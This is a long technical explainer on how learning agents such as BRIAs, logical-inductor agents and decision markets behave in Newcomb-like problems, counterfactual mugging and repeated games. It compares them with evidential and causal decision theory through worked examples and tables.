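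This matches what LIEDT does against a predictor with the same prices. It also matches Bell and colleagues' theorem about reinforcement learners, because a BRIA that settles under these conditions must do as well as the best act would given its policy, so its policy is ratifiable. The Simplified Adversarial Offer changes in the same way. If a₁ pays 1 with probability p, where p is now the agent's chance of taking a₀, the agent can settle only at p = 1/2. It still averages 1/2, as the guarantee theorem requires, but it takes the certain option only half the time.

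Predictors may fall between these two cases. Suppose the predictor in the paper's variant sees the actual choice with probability r, independently of everything else, and otherwise uses p. One box is then better than both by

r/2 − (1 − r) × p/4

If r is below 1/3, p can settle only where this difference is zero, which is at p = 2r / (1 − r). If r is above 1/3, taking one box is better for every value of p.

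| Chance that the predictor sees the choice | Where p can settle | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 1/3 or more | 1 | 0.75 |

The threshold is this high because the paper's variant pays a large bonus for two-boxing. With the usual prizes, a BRIA that settles has a threshold of 0.1%, the same as LIEDT and LICDT.

So the BRIA criterion can also have the problem that "A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" identifies in regret minimisation. Its one advantage is that it counts only rewards that the agent has received, so a designer can protect one-boxing by letting the predictor know about each test in advance. Taking both boxes then yields a reward of only 1/4 in the tests, and hypotheses that promise more build up a bad record. Regret counts against a one-boxer even if the predictor foresees every departure from one-boxing, because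 the calculation assumes that the box would still have been full.

The hypotheses must not be able to predict which rounds are tests. If they could, one might promise nothing in the test rounds and a large reward for two-boxing in all the others. The paper proves that testing a hypothesis in rounds where it promises nothing cannot help justify rejecting it. The agent would have to test it in the other rounds, where the predictor expects one-boxing, so two-boxing yields a high reward.

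### Two BRIAs in the prisoner's dilemma

Oesterheld and colleagues establish their result about games by having two players arrange tests of this kind between them. They call it a folk theorem, after a family of results in game theory showing that many outcomes are possible when players meet repeatedly. A player's maximin payoff is the most the player can guarantee with a single act, whatever the other does. They prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are two BRIAs whose play comes as close to it as we like. Conversely, BRIAs that consider at least the simplest hypotheses always average at least their maximin payoffs.

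In Yudkowsky and Soares's prisoner's dilemma, the maximin payoff is $1,000, which a player can secure by defecting. Mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 each, so two BRIAs can settle on it. The construction works roughly like this, with figures chosen for illustration:

- In 98% of rounds both players cooperate, and neither tests any hypothesis.
- In the other 2%, a shared random draw picks one player and an act for that player to test. The other player responds with whatever act is worst for the tester, which here is always to defect.
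- Each player estimates its reward at $500,000 in every round.

The players earn about $985,000 a round, so neither overestimates. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises $1,001,000 exceeds the estimate, so the agent has to test it. But the other player defects in the test rounds too, so the hypothesis earns only $1,000 and its record falls by $1,000,000 each time. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises more than $500,000 earns nothing in its tests, so its record also falls. The agents therefore meet the coverage condition and keep cooperating.

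BRIAs care only about the current round, so their cooperation doesn't depend on fear of what happens in later rounds, as the familiar kind does. A player that tests defection meets defection in that same round, so it learns from its record that defecting brings less reward than cooperating.

The theorem shows what BRIAs can do, using BRIAs designed to reach a chosen outcome. The construction gives both players the same random draw, hides it from the hypotheses, and has each player punish the other's tests. It also lets both players keep estimating their earnings at half the true amount, since the criterion doesn't forbid underestimating. Two agents built by separate companies would have no obvious reason to share any of these features.

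The players can also end up defecting. Mutual defection pays exactly the maximin amount, so the first half of the theorem, which requires a payoff at least slightly above that amount, doesn't cover it. But if each player tests hypotheses at times the other can't foresee, the argument about the two boxes applies here too. At any fixed chance that the other player cooperates, defecting pays $1,000 more, so if both players' probabilities settle, they settle on defection.

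Exact copies that get the same inputs learn to cooperate, as copies of logical inductors do. Their choices always match, so the guarantee theorem applies to cooperating. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld explains that this cooperation is fragile, because a hypothesis could recommend defecting only when one pixel in one copy's view of a wall has a certain value. If the other copy sees a different wall, the two no longer defect in the same rounds, and defecting becomes profitable.

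Oesterheld's experiments mostly ended in defection, but the hypotheses in them were simple, and none tried to coordinate with the other agent's hypotheses. A possible remedy is to let hypotheses request tests at times that correlate across the two agents. The criterion permits this, but the plain auction doesn't provide it. Oesterheld was unsure whether cooperation could arise without tuning the two agents to be nearly identical. Versions of the paper also differ on this, and one of their results has BRIAs playing a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing its act alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is for both players to defect.

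### How far BRIAs side with EDT

Oesterheld and colleagues say that BRIAs generally agree with EDT in simple cases. Their example is one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which they derive from the guarantee theorem. That theorem covers predictors that reward one-boxing whenever the agent does it, so the example doesn't extend to a predictor that knows only p.

That case counts against the example more than against the broader statement, because an EDT agent that knew p as well as the predictor did would also take both boxes, for the reason that Jeffrey and Eells gave. A BRIA agrees with EDT because it judges each recommendation by the rewards that followed when the agent took the recommended act. The average of those rewards estimates E[U | a] if the tests are typical of the rounds in which the agent takes that act. The estimate can be far off otherwise, as in the folk theorem's construction,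 where cooperating earns nothing in the tests and about $1,000,000 in the ordinary rounds.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* notes that a BRIA isn't designed to maximise expected utility, although it comes to do so when it chooses among lotteries whose average payoffs its hypotheses can compute. Its authors know of no formal account in the philosophical literature of how to assign the conditional probabilities that EDT needs in Newcomb-like problems, so there is no exact standard to compare a BRIA with. The paper also conjectures that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that randomises its acts. If so, some BRIAs would be closely related to LIEDT.

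## Can these agents keep to a policy fixed before they learn?

Several of the agents described so far did worse because of something they knew when they chose. A decision market whose traders had looked inside the opaque box earned $11,000 instead of $990,000, and agents that read the blackmailer's letter before choosing learned to pay. One remedy is to choose a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, before the observation arrives. An agent that does this is called updateless. For a logical inductor, it is hard to find an earlier state of belief that is good enough to base this choice on.

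### A coin that has already landed

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a trustworthy predictor that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

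0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. EDT and CDT agree about this, because the agent already knows how the coin landed, and paying is neither a cause nor a sign of any further reward. Both theories tell an agent that acts on its latest beliefs to refuse. The agent would pay only if it applied the formula to its beliefs from before the toss.

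Whether paying is the better policy also depends on those earlier beliefs. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a second predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. With Nesov's stakes, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting the second predictor instead of the first is below about 33%.

### Garrabrant's hidden bit

Garrabrant built a version of this problem for logical inductors. On day n the agent takes $5 or $10, and there is a random bit b_n, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows the bit when it chooses, but the predictor doesn't. The agent's utility is

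U_n = (A_n + b_n × 100 × Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)) / 1000

where Q_n is the predictor's probability that the agent takes the $5 if the bit is 0. When the bit is 1, the agent therefore gets a large reward for what it would have done had the bit been 0. The predictor is much more powerful than the agent. It can foresee the agent's exploration, and Garrabrant assumes that it knows what the agent would do if someone fed it a false value of the bit.

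If the predictor is accurate, the four possible policies earn the following:

| Policy | Utility if b = 0 | Utility if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take $5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take $5 if b = 0 and $10 if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take $10 if b = 0 and $5 if b = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

An agent that didn't know the bit would learn to take the $5, because the predictor would foresee its experiments and reward it for them. An agent that knows the bit takes the $10 either way. If the bit is 0, the prediction is multiplied by zero, so only the money matters. If the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0, which its current action can't change. Knowing the bit lowers the agent's average payoff from 0.055 to 0.010, even though the best policy uses the bit and earns 0.0575.

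Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. People who want to be able to hide a secret someday may have to be evasive even when they have nothing to hide. The example also matters for self-modifying agents. Before learning the bit, an agent that knows it will take the $10 regardless would want to commit itself to taking the $5, and would prefer to have a different decision theory.

### Why an inductor has no prior to go back to

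A Bayesian agent can solve the problem by following updateless decision theory (UDT). It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every combination of observations and outcomes, and its later beliefs are the prior conditioned on what it has seen. To choose a policy, it returns to the prior, where the bit is 1 with probability one half, and picks the policy with the highest average in the table.

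A logical inductor's prices on day n come from n days of trading, not from conditioning its earlier prices. Going back to a day when it was uncertain about the bit therefore also means going back to worse beliefs about everything else, including what each policy would earn.

Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) describes the same difficulty in terms of control. In the Bayesian case, the agent reasons as well at the start as it ever will, so it can write down a policy for its later selves to follow blindly. When an agent also learns mathematics, its later selves reason better than it does. The early agent can't list a response to every mathematical fact they may discover, so it has to hand control to a more powerful program that it doesn't fully understand.

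In the hidden-bit example, a designer could keep the bit from the agent until it had chosen a policy. That doesn't work if the bit is a digit of π that the agent can calculate. Universal inductors don't solve this problem, even though they have a proper probability distribution at every stage and learn a theory by conditioning on its sentences. Garrabrant explains in *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* that such an inductor is uncertain about which theory it is in, not about what a computation will output. A string that matches π for a long time and then departs from it is much more complex than π, so a powerful universal inductor already assigns it very low probability. The inductor therefore has no state in which it understands the problem but still gives a distant digit even odds.

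### Letting an earlier market choose

The most direct repair is the policy selection that Demski proposed in 2017. To act on day n, the agent first runs its inductor only to a much earlier day f(n), such as log n. It uses those early prices to choose a policy, which is a program that takes in the full day-n prices and outputs an act. It chooses by EDT's formula, with policies in place of acts, and sometimes explores by picking a policy at random. The early market may not handle sentences about day n, so it estimates how well each policy does across all the days on which the agent would use the same early prices.

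Demski applied this to counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact in place of the coin. The agent learns to pay if the fact is too hard to compute by day f(n). The method should also work on the hidden bit, although Demski doesn't work through that case. On day f(n) the bit for day n is still unknown, and the predictor foresees which policy the agent will adopt, even when the agent is exploring. The early market therefore learns the averages in the table and picks the policy worth 0.0575.

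A commenter, Stuart Armstrong, suggested that the agent could commit to ignoring what it knows about the coin. Demski answered that information doesn't divide neatly into things to ignore and things to act on, and that the agent should decide how to react to each piece. In the hidden-bit example, an agent that ignores the bit earns at most 0.055, and one that reacts to it in the right way earns slightly more.

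Policy selection also takes one box when the agent can simulate its predictor, as long as the agent chooses before it can work out the prediction. But it fails on Troll Bridge, because the earlier market it uses to choose also finds the proof that crossing is bad, only later.

### Choosing too early or too late

The result depends on f, and Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how to choose f. For illustration, suppose the bit for day n is a digit that takes √n days to compute, so the digit for day 1,000,000 takes 1,000 days. If f(n) is n/2, the agent chooses its policy using the prices of day 500,000, long after the digit is known. Whenever the digit is 0, the agent picks a policy of taking the $10, the predictor foresees this, and the average falls back to 0.010.

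If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent chooses its policy using the prices of day 20. The digit is safely unknown then, but logical induction guarantees almost nothing about prices that early. Taking the $5 when the bit is 0 looks worthwhile only if the market gives the bit more than a 1 in 21 chance of being 1. If the market wrongly puts that chance at 4%, the agent will choose to take the $10 in both cases, and it will follow that policy even though later prices are much better.

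In another of Demski's examples, an agent's creator wants flowers planted and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant them, but never having existed would be worse for it. Policy selection makes the agent plant the flowers only if it chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists. It could infer this from axioms about itself or from any sense data, so it may have to choose while knowing very little.

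Richard Ngo proposed adding a level, so that a very early market decides how a somewhat later one will choose the policy. Martín Soto replied that each added level protects more against learning too much, but also gives more power to the market with the worst beliefs. Soto thinks no general method can find the right moment to fix the policy, because a designer who knew exactly which information to use would already have thought about all of it or been lucky. Soto's *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems* adds that updateless agents probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can get stuck with bad starting beliefs and fail to coordinate with one another.

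Demski came to share some of these doubts. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski 2019) points out that thinking for longer is a kind of updating. Policy selection works well only if the agent can tell from its early beliefs how poor those beliefs are, so that it can put off the choice. Logical induction doesn't guarantee this.

The post also argues that updateless agents coordinate badly with each other. In games like chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, an agent that commits to going straight beats one that watches and responds. But if both try to commit first, each has to choose before learning about the other, which Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Demski still thought agents should be updateless about ordinary observations, but was uncomfortable treating mathematical facts so differently.

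*Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, offers a partial answer to the question of timing: the agent should learn everything that stays the same in the predictor's imagined alternative, and only then choose a policy. Suppose a predictor pays $2 if a bit is 1, provided that the agent would pay $1 if it were 0. The agent can first look at a clue that matches the bit 75% of the time. Always paying earns $0.50 on average. Agreeing to pay only when the clue points to 1 earns

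0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

This works only if the predictor keeps the clue fixed when it imagines the other value of the bit. By this standard, an agent facing Garrabrant's predictor should choose before it learns the bit but after it learns everything else.

The advice is harder to follow when the bit is a digit of π, because it is unclear what else would change if the digit were different. The post compares two hypothetical inductors. In one, most of the money belongs to traders that compute π in ways the predictor can recognise and alter. In the other, the traders' methods are too obscure for that. The predictor may then reach different conclusions about what the two inductors would do, and reward only one. The post concludes that the problem is unfair because the reward depends on how an agent thinks, not on what it does.

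Researchers are still working on updateless agents. The post series *UDT1.01* is an attempt to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions, for several versions of UDT, under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time.

### Judging a strategy by its average

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (Demski 2017), an earlier proposal, avoids choosing a moment. The agent faces a sequence of similar problems and calculates the average utility that each strategy on a finite list would have achieved on the problems so far. It switches strategies only when another is ahead by more than a small margin ε. Demski proves that the agent's long-run average comes within ε of the best strategy's, provided that the averages converge and early mistakes eventually stop mattering.

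In the hidden-bit example, the table's last column gives each strategy's average. If the margin ε is below 0.0025, the agent would settle on the best policy even though it knows the bit each day. If the margin is larger, it might stay with always taking the $5.

The agent needs to calculate reliably what it would have earned under another strategy, and Demski assumes it can. The agent's choice also depends on which problems the designer puts in the sequence. If the sequence includes only days when the bit is 0, taking the $10 earns more on average, so the agent takes it. Demski compares choosing the sequence to choosing a prior. The method also ignores the possibility that a single early decision matters forever.

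*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) describes an agent that uses the inductor's estimate for the current problem instead of an average. The designer supplies a finite list of "embedders", programs that take a strategy and return the utility it would earn. The agent discards any embedder whose output for the agent itself doesn't match the utility the agent receives. It then picks the remaining embedder with the highest achievable utility and follows the best strategy for it.

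This agent takes one box when it can simulate its predictor. The correct embedder puts the strategy "always take one box" in the predictor's model as well as in the agent's place, so the strategy earns the million. The agent doesn't need to explore to discover this.

But the agent doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging, because it estimates utilities after learning how the coin landed. It should fail on the hidden bit for the same reason. When the bit is 0, the agent takes the $10 because that earns more, so an accurate predictor withholds the reward when the bit is 1.

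The 2018 writeup also gives a counterexample to an earlier claim that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list. A predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent not to take. One of the boxes is shiny, which makes it worth $10 in itself. The agent ends up taking each box about half the time and averages about $5, while either fixed choice would have averaged about $500.

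Demski's *Where Does ADT Go Wrong* had made a different objection, that two such agents playing chicken would crash because each would adopt an embedder in which the other driver sees its strategy and swerves. The writeup replies that after enough crashes, this embedder no longer matches the utility the agent receives, so the agent discards it and learns to swerve.

### A decision market in policies

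Nobody seems to have analysed a decision market over whole policies, so the following is an inference from how such markets set prices. A market that opens after the coin lands tails would price paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, so the institution would refuse. Suppose instead that the market closes before the toss and its contracts are on the policies "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked". If the predictor forecasts the institution's policy and the institution is sure to keep to it, the contracts trade at $4,950 and $0, so the institution adopts "pay if asked" and pays on tails. In the hidden-bit example, the four contracts would trade at the averages in the table.

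A market like this behaves updatelessly only because it closes before the coin is flipped and the institution has promised to follow its result. Once the coin has landed tails, a second market would price keeping the policy at −$100 and dropping it at $0. If the predictor expects the institution to hold that second market and follow it, the predictor won't pay the $10,000, and the policy chosen by the first market is worth nothing.

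Traders who learn the hidden bit early would also spoil the result. If they learn that it is 0, they price each policy by the first column of figures, and the market chooses to take the $10. The predictor foresees that too, so the institution gets no reward when the bit is 1. If the bit is a digit of π, someone may have computed it before the market closes, however early that is.

There may also be too many policies to trade. With two acts and k yes-or-no facts to respond to, there are 2 to the power 2ᵏ policies. Three facts allow 256 policies and five allow more than four billion, so someone would have to choose a short list to trade.

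### What a BRIA counts as one decision

Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion counts only the current round. They don't apply it to counterfactual mugging, but it implies an answer for the hidden bit. Suppose a BRIA sees the bit before choosing and follows the best policy, earning 0.005 when the bit is 0 and 0.110 when it is 1. A hypothesis that always recommends the $10 could promise 0.010 and 0.110 and keep both promises. The agent's estimates would eventually have to average at least 0.060 while its rewards averaged only 0.0575, and the criterion forbids such overestimation. By the same reasoning, if the predictor's forecasts settle down, the BRIA must take the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and it ends up with 0.010.

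The result changes if each round begins before the bit is known and the options are the four policies. The best policy then yields a random reward that averages 0.0575, and by the theorem about random payoffs, a BRIA earns at least that much in the long run. The designer can therefore make a BRIA behave updatelessly by choosing what counts as one decision. This fails if a hypothesis can compute the bit in advance, because it can then promise 0.010 for taking the $10 whenever the bit is 0.

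A BRIA also has no reason to make this change itself. An agent that cared about later rounds might accept a small loss now to bind itself to the better policy from then on. But under the BRIA criterion, a hypothesis that recommends this loss gets credit only for the current round's reward, which the loss reduces.

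## Can the decision theory be read off the mechanism?

A BRIA facing the hidden bit takes the $10 if it chooses among acts, but it adopts the best policy if the designer makes policies its options. The auction works the same way in both cases, so a mechanism's rules alone don't fix its behaviour. They might still fix its decision theory, since an agent that applies EDT to policies is still applying EDT. If they do, a designer could inspect a formula or a payout rule, identify the decision theory it implements, and predict the agent's choices from what philosophers know about that theory.

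### Doing what has worked well

The case for inferring the decision theory from the mechanism is strongest when E[U | a] appears in the mechanism itself. LIEDT calculates E[U | a] from the inductor's prices, and refunds push a decision market's prices towards it.

A learner can follow EDT without a formula for expected utility. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, considers an agent that faces a series of similar Newcomb-like problems and follows the "law of effect" by doing whatever has been followed by high rewards in the past. Oesterheld shows that this amounts to EDT and calls the result trivial to prove. The learner compares the average rewards that followed each act, which doesn't require estimating what the other act would have earned. Over many similar rounds, those averages approach E[U | a].

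This reasoning requires the learner to have tried every act often enough. It also requires the earlier rounds to resemble the present one in everything that affects the reward, and that is harder to guarantee. Take the predictor from Bell and colleagues, which knows only the learner's probability p of taking one box, with their prizes of 10 and 5. Suppose the learner took one box 90% of the time in the first half of its history and 10% of the time in the second half:

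| Rounds | Average reward after one box | Average reward after both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| First half (p = 0.9) | 9 | 14 |
| Second half (p = 0.1) | 1 | 6 |
| All rounds | 8.2 | 6.8 |

Taking both boxes did better by 5 in each half, yet taking one box did better overall, because most of the one-boxing happened while the box was usually full. A learner that counts all these rounds as similar will take one box, while a learner that compares only rounds with the same p will take both. Both repeat what worked well and use averages conditional on an act, but they differ in what else they condition on, which EDT's formula doesn't specify.

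Bell and colleagues point to a related difference between their learners and those in Oesterheld's note. Their learners choose a policy but assign values to acts, whereas the usual approach assigns values directly to whatever the agent chooses. Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, apply selection to types of player instead. One type considers its own predictability and takes one box, and the other ignores it and takes both. Predictors can see a player's type, so evolution favours the one-boxers. Because selection acts on the same type that the predictor sees, a gap like the one in the table cannot arise.

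### What the agent knows about itself

LIEDT uses EDT's formula, but it takes both boxes against a predictor that uses the same prices. LICDT, which is supposed to be causal, takes one box against a predictor that knows its act. Demski attributes these choices to two features that the agents share.

One is self-knowledge. A logical inductor learns the probabilities of the agent's own acts, so the agent compares its acts with its policy already taken into account, and it can settle only on a choice that is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues define this precisely. Let q_π(a) be the expected reward for act a when the agent follows policy π and the environment responds to π. Then

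π is strongly ratifiable if every act it sometimes takes has the highest q_π(a) of all the available acts

π is weakly ratifiable if all the acts it sometimes takes have the same q_π(a)

Any policy that always takes the same act is weakly ratifiable, including always taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The strong condition also covers acts the policy never takes. If the predictor knows only the policy, always taking both boxes is the only policy that meets the strong condition.

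A ratifiable policy may have to be random. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting there. A traveller who is confident of choosing one city should therefore choose the other. Schwarz suggests that when no act is best conditional on being chosen, the agent should remain undecided, in a state where no option looks better than continued indecision. Bell and colleagues give survival a value of 10 and let Death know the traveller's policy but not the outcome of a random choice. The only strongly ratifiable policy is then to pick each city with equal probability, which earns 5 on average, while always picking the same city earns nothing. Ratifiability leads to the best policy here, although it leads to the worst one in Newcomb's problem.

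The other shared feature is exploration. Under Demski's proposed "law of logical causality", an agent must treat an event as an effect of its act if learning about the event changes the probability it assigns to that act. The idea is that earlier events influence the act only through the agent's deliberation, so an agent that knows the state of its deliberation learns nothing more about its act from them. Anything that does tell it more must come afterwards. LICDT obeys this law even when a Newcomb predictor foresees its experiments, although the prediction came first.

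Demski also doubts that the textbook comparison gives the two theories the same problem. It gives CDT a full account of what causes what, but gives EDT only a correlation between the act and the prediction. An EDT agent with the full account might also take both boxes, for the reason Jeffrey and Eells gave.

An agent can also know too little about itself. In another of Demski's examples, half of all robots gain 10 utility from smoking and the other half lose 1. A hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, which loses the robot 100 utility. The part of each robot that holds its beliefs has no access to the robot's values. A smoke-lover that follows EDT therefore treats smoking as evidence that it is a smoke-lover and that the hunter is coming. If the robots that dislike smoking still smoke 1% of the time as exploration, smoke-lovers end up smoking about 1.5% of the time,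 the rate at which smoking and abstaining look equally good to them.

A smoke-lover that followed CDT would always smoke. So would one that followed EDT and knew its own values, because it would expect the hunter either way and compare −90 for smoking with −100 for not smoking. Two robots with the same values in the same situation would therefore make opposite choices under EDT if only one of them knew its values.

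### When do LIEDT and LICDT agree?

Demski tried to find the conditions under which the two agents behave alike. The broadest class of problems considered is what Demski calls "fair" decision problems, which meet two conditions:

- If two agents take each act with the same long-run probability, each act has the same long-run expected utility for both of them.
- An act's expected utility is the same whether the agent takes it deliberately or as exploration.

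Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, whether the predictor knows the act or only the inductor's price for it. Troll Bridge is not fair, because the troll treats exploratory crossings differently. Demski also calls a fair problem "continuous" if small changes in the probabilities lead to only small changes in the expected utilities.

| Kind of problem | Claim about LIEDT and LICDT | Status |
|---|---|---|
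| Utility depends only on the act, never changes, and differs from act to act | Both converge to the same distribution of acts | Proved |
| Continuous and fair | If either converges, it converges to an equilibrium, where the agent has no reason to change its probabilities | Follows from the definitions |
| Continuous, with utility fixed by the act and the inductor's probabilities | Both have the same set of possible end points, if one considers every possible logical inductor | Conjectured |

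Demski calls the proved theorem "fairly boring", and the proof is short. Exploration keeps providing evidence about every act, so the inductor learns all the utilities and both agents take the best act whenever they aren't exploring. But the theorem also applies to Newcomb's problem with a predictor that always knows the act, because the agent's utility then depends only on the act. It therefore shows that the agents modelled on EDT and CDT agree in a problem where the two theories themselves disagree.

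When the predictor knows only the price, both agents take two boxes, but Demski has a separate argument for that case. The conjecture would extend the agreement to many similar problems. It doesn't imply that a particular LIEDT agent and a particular LICDT agent will act alike, since they may settle at different equilibria or never settle.

Demski's larger hope is that EDT and CDT coincide whenever an agent's choices are ratifiable, the agent obeys the law of logical causality, and the environment does not depend on whether the agent is exploring. Nobody has stated these conditions formally enough to prove this. The law of logical causality also changes what CDT means, because it requires treating a prediction as an effect of the act. A causal decision theorist who knows that the prediction came first would not accept this, so the result would concern a version of CDT that most defenders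 of CDT reject.

### Does a market follow either theory?

Dynomight denies that futarchy satisfies EDT or CDT. Traders' beliefs differ, so the price of an option need not match any one trader's conditional value.

Dynomight's example of a coin market with a random closing time supports a negative answer. An agent that had the traders' information and had to pick a coin immediately would flip coin A. EDT and CDT both recommend this, since picking a coin neither affects how it is bent nor gives evidence about it. But if the market closes before the announcement, it flips coin B, which neither theory recommends.

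The price of B is still a conditional expectation: the chance of heads given that the market flips B at some point, including cases where the announcement comes first and shows that B is good. At an early close, the decision-maker needs the chance of heads given that the market flips B now. A defender could therefore say that the market uses EDT's formula but conditions on too broad an event. In Newcomb's problem without informed traders, no later announcement separates the two events, so the price is the ordinary conditional value and calling the market evidential is not misleading.

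### Agents made of parts

Even if each part of a mechanism follows a known theory, the whole may follow a different one. With Oesterheld's approval-directed agent, which maximises a score from an overseer, the two theories combine as follows:

| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Behaviour if the overseer sees the money | Behaviour if the overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | EDT | EDT | EDT |
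| EDT | CDT | EDT | CDT |
| CDT | EDT | CDT | EDT |
| CDT | CDT | CDT | CDT |

Suppose the overseer sees only the act, the predictor is right 90% of the time and the prizes are the usual $1,000,000 and $1,000. An evidential overseer scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. A causal agent takes one box to get the higher score, although it would take both if it cared about the money instead.

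Once the agent has acted, causal and evidential theorists agree that E[U | a] is the most accurate estimate of what it achieved. But an overseer who believes in CDT and reports that estimate will train the agent to take one box. To train it to take both, as CDT recommends, the overseer must give scores they know to be inaccurate.

Oesterheld's proofs cover a single decision and assume that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. They describe two extremes, but an overseer may draw on both the act and its results. In that case, Oesterheld advises making sure that the agent and the overseer share a decision theory.

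The parts may also be decision theories the agent is unsure about. In *The evidentialist's wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2019) argue that an altruist in this position should usually act as EDT advises, even if they think CDT is much more likely to be right. The argument assumes that people should hedge, giving more weight to a theory when the stakes are higher under it. One way to hedge is to multiply each option's value under each theory by the probability that the theory is correct, and add up the results.

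In their main example, box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B contains ten doses if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only B. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, EDT expects 9.9 lives saved from taking one box and 1.1 from taking both, a difference of 8.8. CDT prefers taking both by one life. An agent that gives EDT a 10% chance of being right compares

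0.1 × 8.8 = 0.88 in favour of one box

0.9 × 1 = 0.90 in favour of both

and takes both by a narrow margin. Now suppose that a second altruist somewhere faces the same problem and always makes the same choice. For EDT, taking one box is now evidence that both of them will save more lives, so its difference doubles to 17.6. For CDT nothing changes, because the agent has no effect on the other altruist. The comparison becomes 1.76 against 0.90, and the agent takes one box. Its values and its confidence in each theory are the same as before. It has only learned that someone else resembles it.

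Correlations can also reduce the stakes for EDT. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an evil twin who makes the same choice and gives half as much money to a harmful cause. This cuts EDT's stake from $9,600 to $4,800 but leaves CDT's at $10,000.

The argument applies only to agents that care about what happens to others, whereas a BRIA counts only its own reward. It also leads to a regress that the paper leaves open. Someone who is unsure about decision theories should presumably also be unsure about how to hedge between them, and then about how to resolve that uncertainty. Even so, the example shows that the decision theory an agent gives the most weight may not be the one its behavior matches, since an agent that gives CDT nine times the weight of EDT can still behave like an evidential agent.

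### More than one place to settle

Some mechanisms have several stable outcomes, and then even a correct account of the formula doesn't determine the act. Bell and colleagues give the example of a coordination game in which two players each pick a or b. Both get 2 if they both pick a, both get 1 if they both pick b, and they get nothing if they differ. The opponent draws its move from the learner's own policy. If the learner picks a with probability p, then

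a earns 2p on average

b earns 1 − p on average

Three policies are strongly ratifiable: always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability p = 1/3. The mixed policy is unstable because a earns more than b when p is above 1/3 and less when p is below it. A learner that starts out mostly choosing b will find that a earns almost nothing, so it will keep earning 1 when it could earn 2 by always choosing a.

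At either stable outcome, an agent that knows p will endorse its current choice whether it uses EDT's formula or CDT's. Watching the learner settle on b therefore doesn't reveal which theory it follows. Knowing the theory isn't enough to predict the move either, because that depends on the learner's early history. If Demski's conjecture is right, LIEDT and LICDT have the same possible outcomes in a game like this one, and the choice of inductor determines which one occurs. Two LIEDT agents could then behave differently while one of them matches an LICDT agent. BRIAs have an even wider range of possible outcomes, since the folk theorem allows almost any pattern of play that gives each player more than it can guarantee alone.

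Other problems may have no stable outcome that a learner can reach. Bell and colleagues consider rock paper scissors against an opponent that again uses the learner's own probabilities, where the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. When the learner mostly plays rock, paper does better. Once it mostly plays paper, scissors does better, and so on. In their experiments, learners kept cycling through the moves in longer and longer phases. Bell and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that some standard learners never settle, even on fixed long-run frequencies. A learner that never settles has no final choice to compare with what EDT or CDT recommends.

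### Four questions about any mechanism

The name of a theory leaves out too much to predict what an agent will do. The cases above suggest asking four more specific questions:

1. Which events settle an estimate? A called-off bet stands whenever the institution picks the option, while LICDT's estimates depend only on exploratory rounds.
2. How does the mechanism learn about acts it doesn't take? It may try them at random, prove what they would lead to, test a hypothesis's promise, or never find out.
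3. What does the predictor know about the mechanism's random choices? It may foresee each draw or know only the probabilities.
4. When do observations enter? The mechanism may choose an act after seeing them, or choose a policy before.

Oesterheld's paper on approval-directed agents left open which decision theory describes modern reinforcement learners, so these learners make a good test. For the learners that Bell and colleagues study, the reward that follows an act determines the estimate for that act, whether the learner took it deliberately or as exploration. If the policy converges, the estimates approach conditional values for an agent that knows its own policy, which looks like EDT. Because the learner keeps trying neglected acts and learning about them, it can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy.

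We can't tell from those two answers how many boxes the learner will take. As with LIEDT, that depends on whether the predictor foresees the act or knows only its probability. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports experiments in which standard learners came to choose the act with the highest expected utility, both in a version of Newcomb's problem and in the prisoner's dilemma. We would expect this if the prediction tracked the act itself, and it doesn't conflict with the theorem about ratifiable policies.

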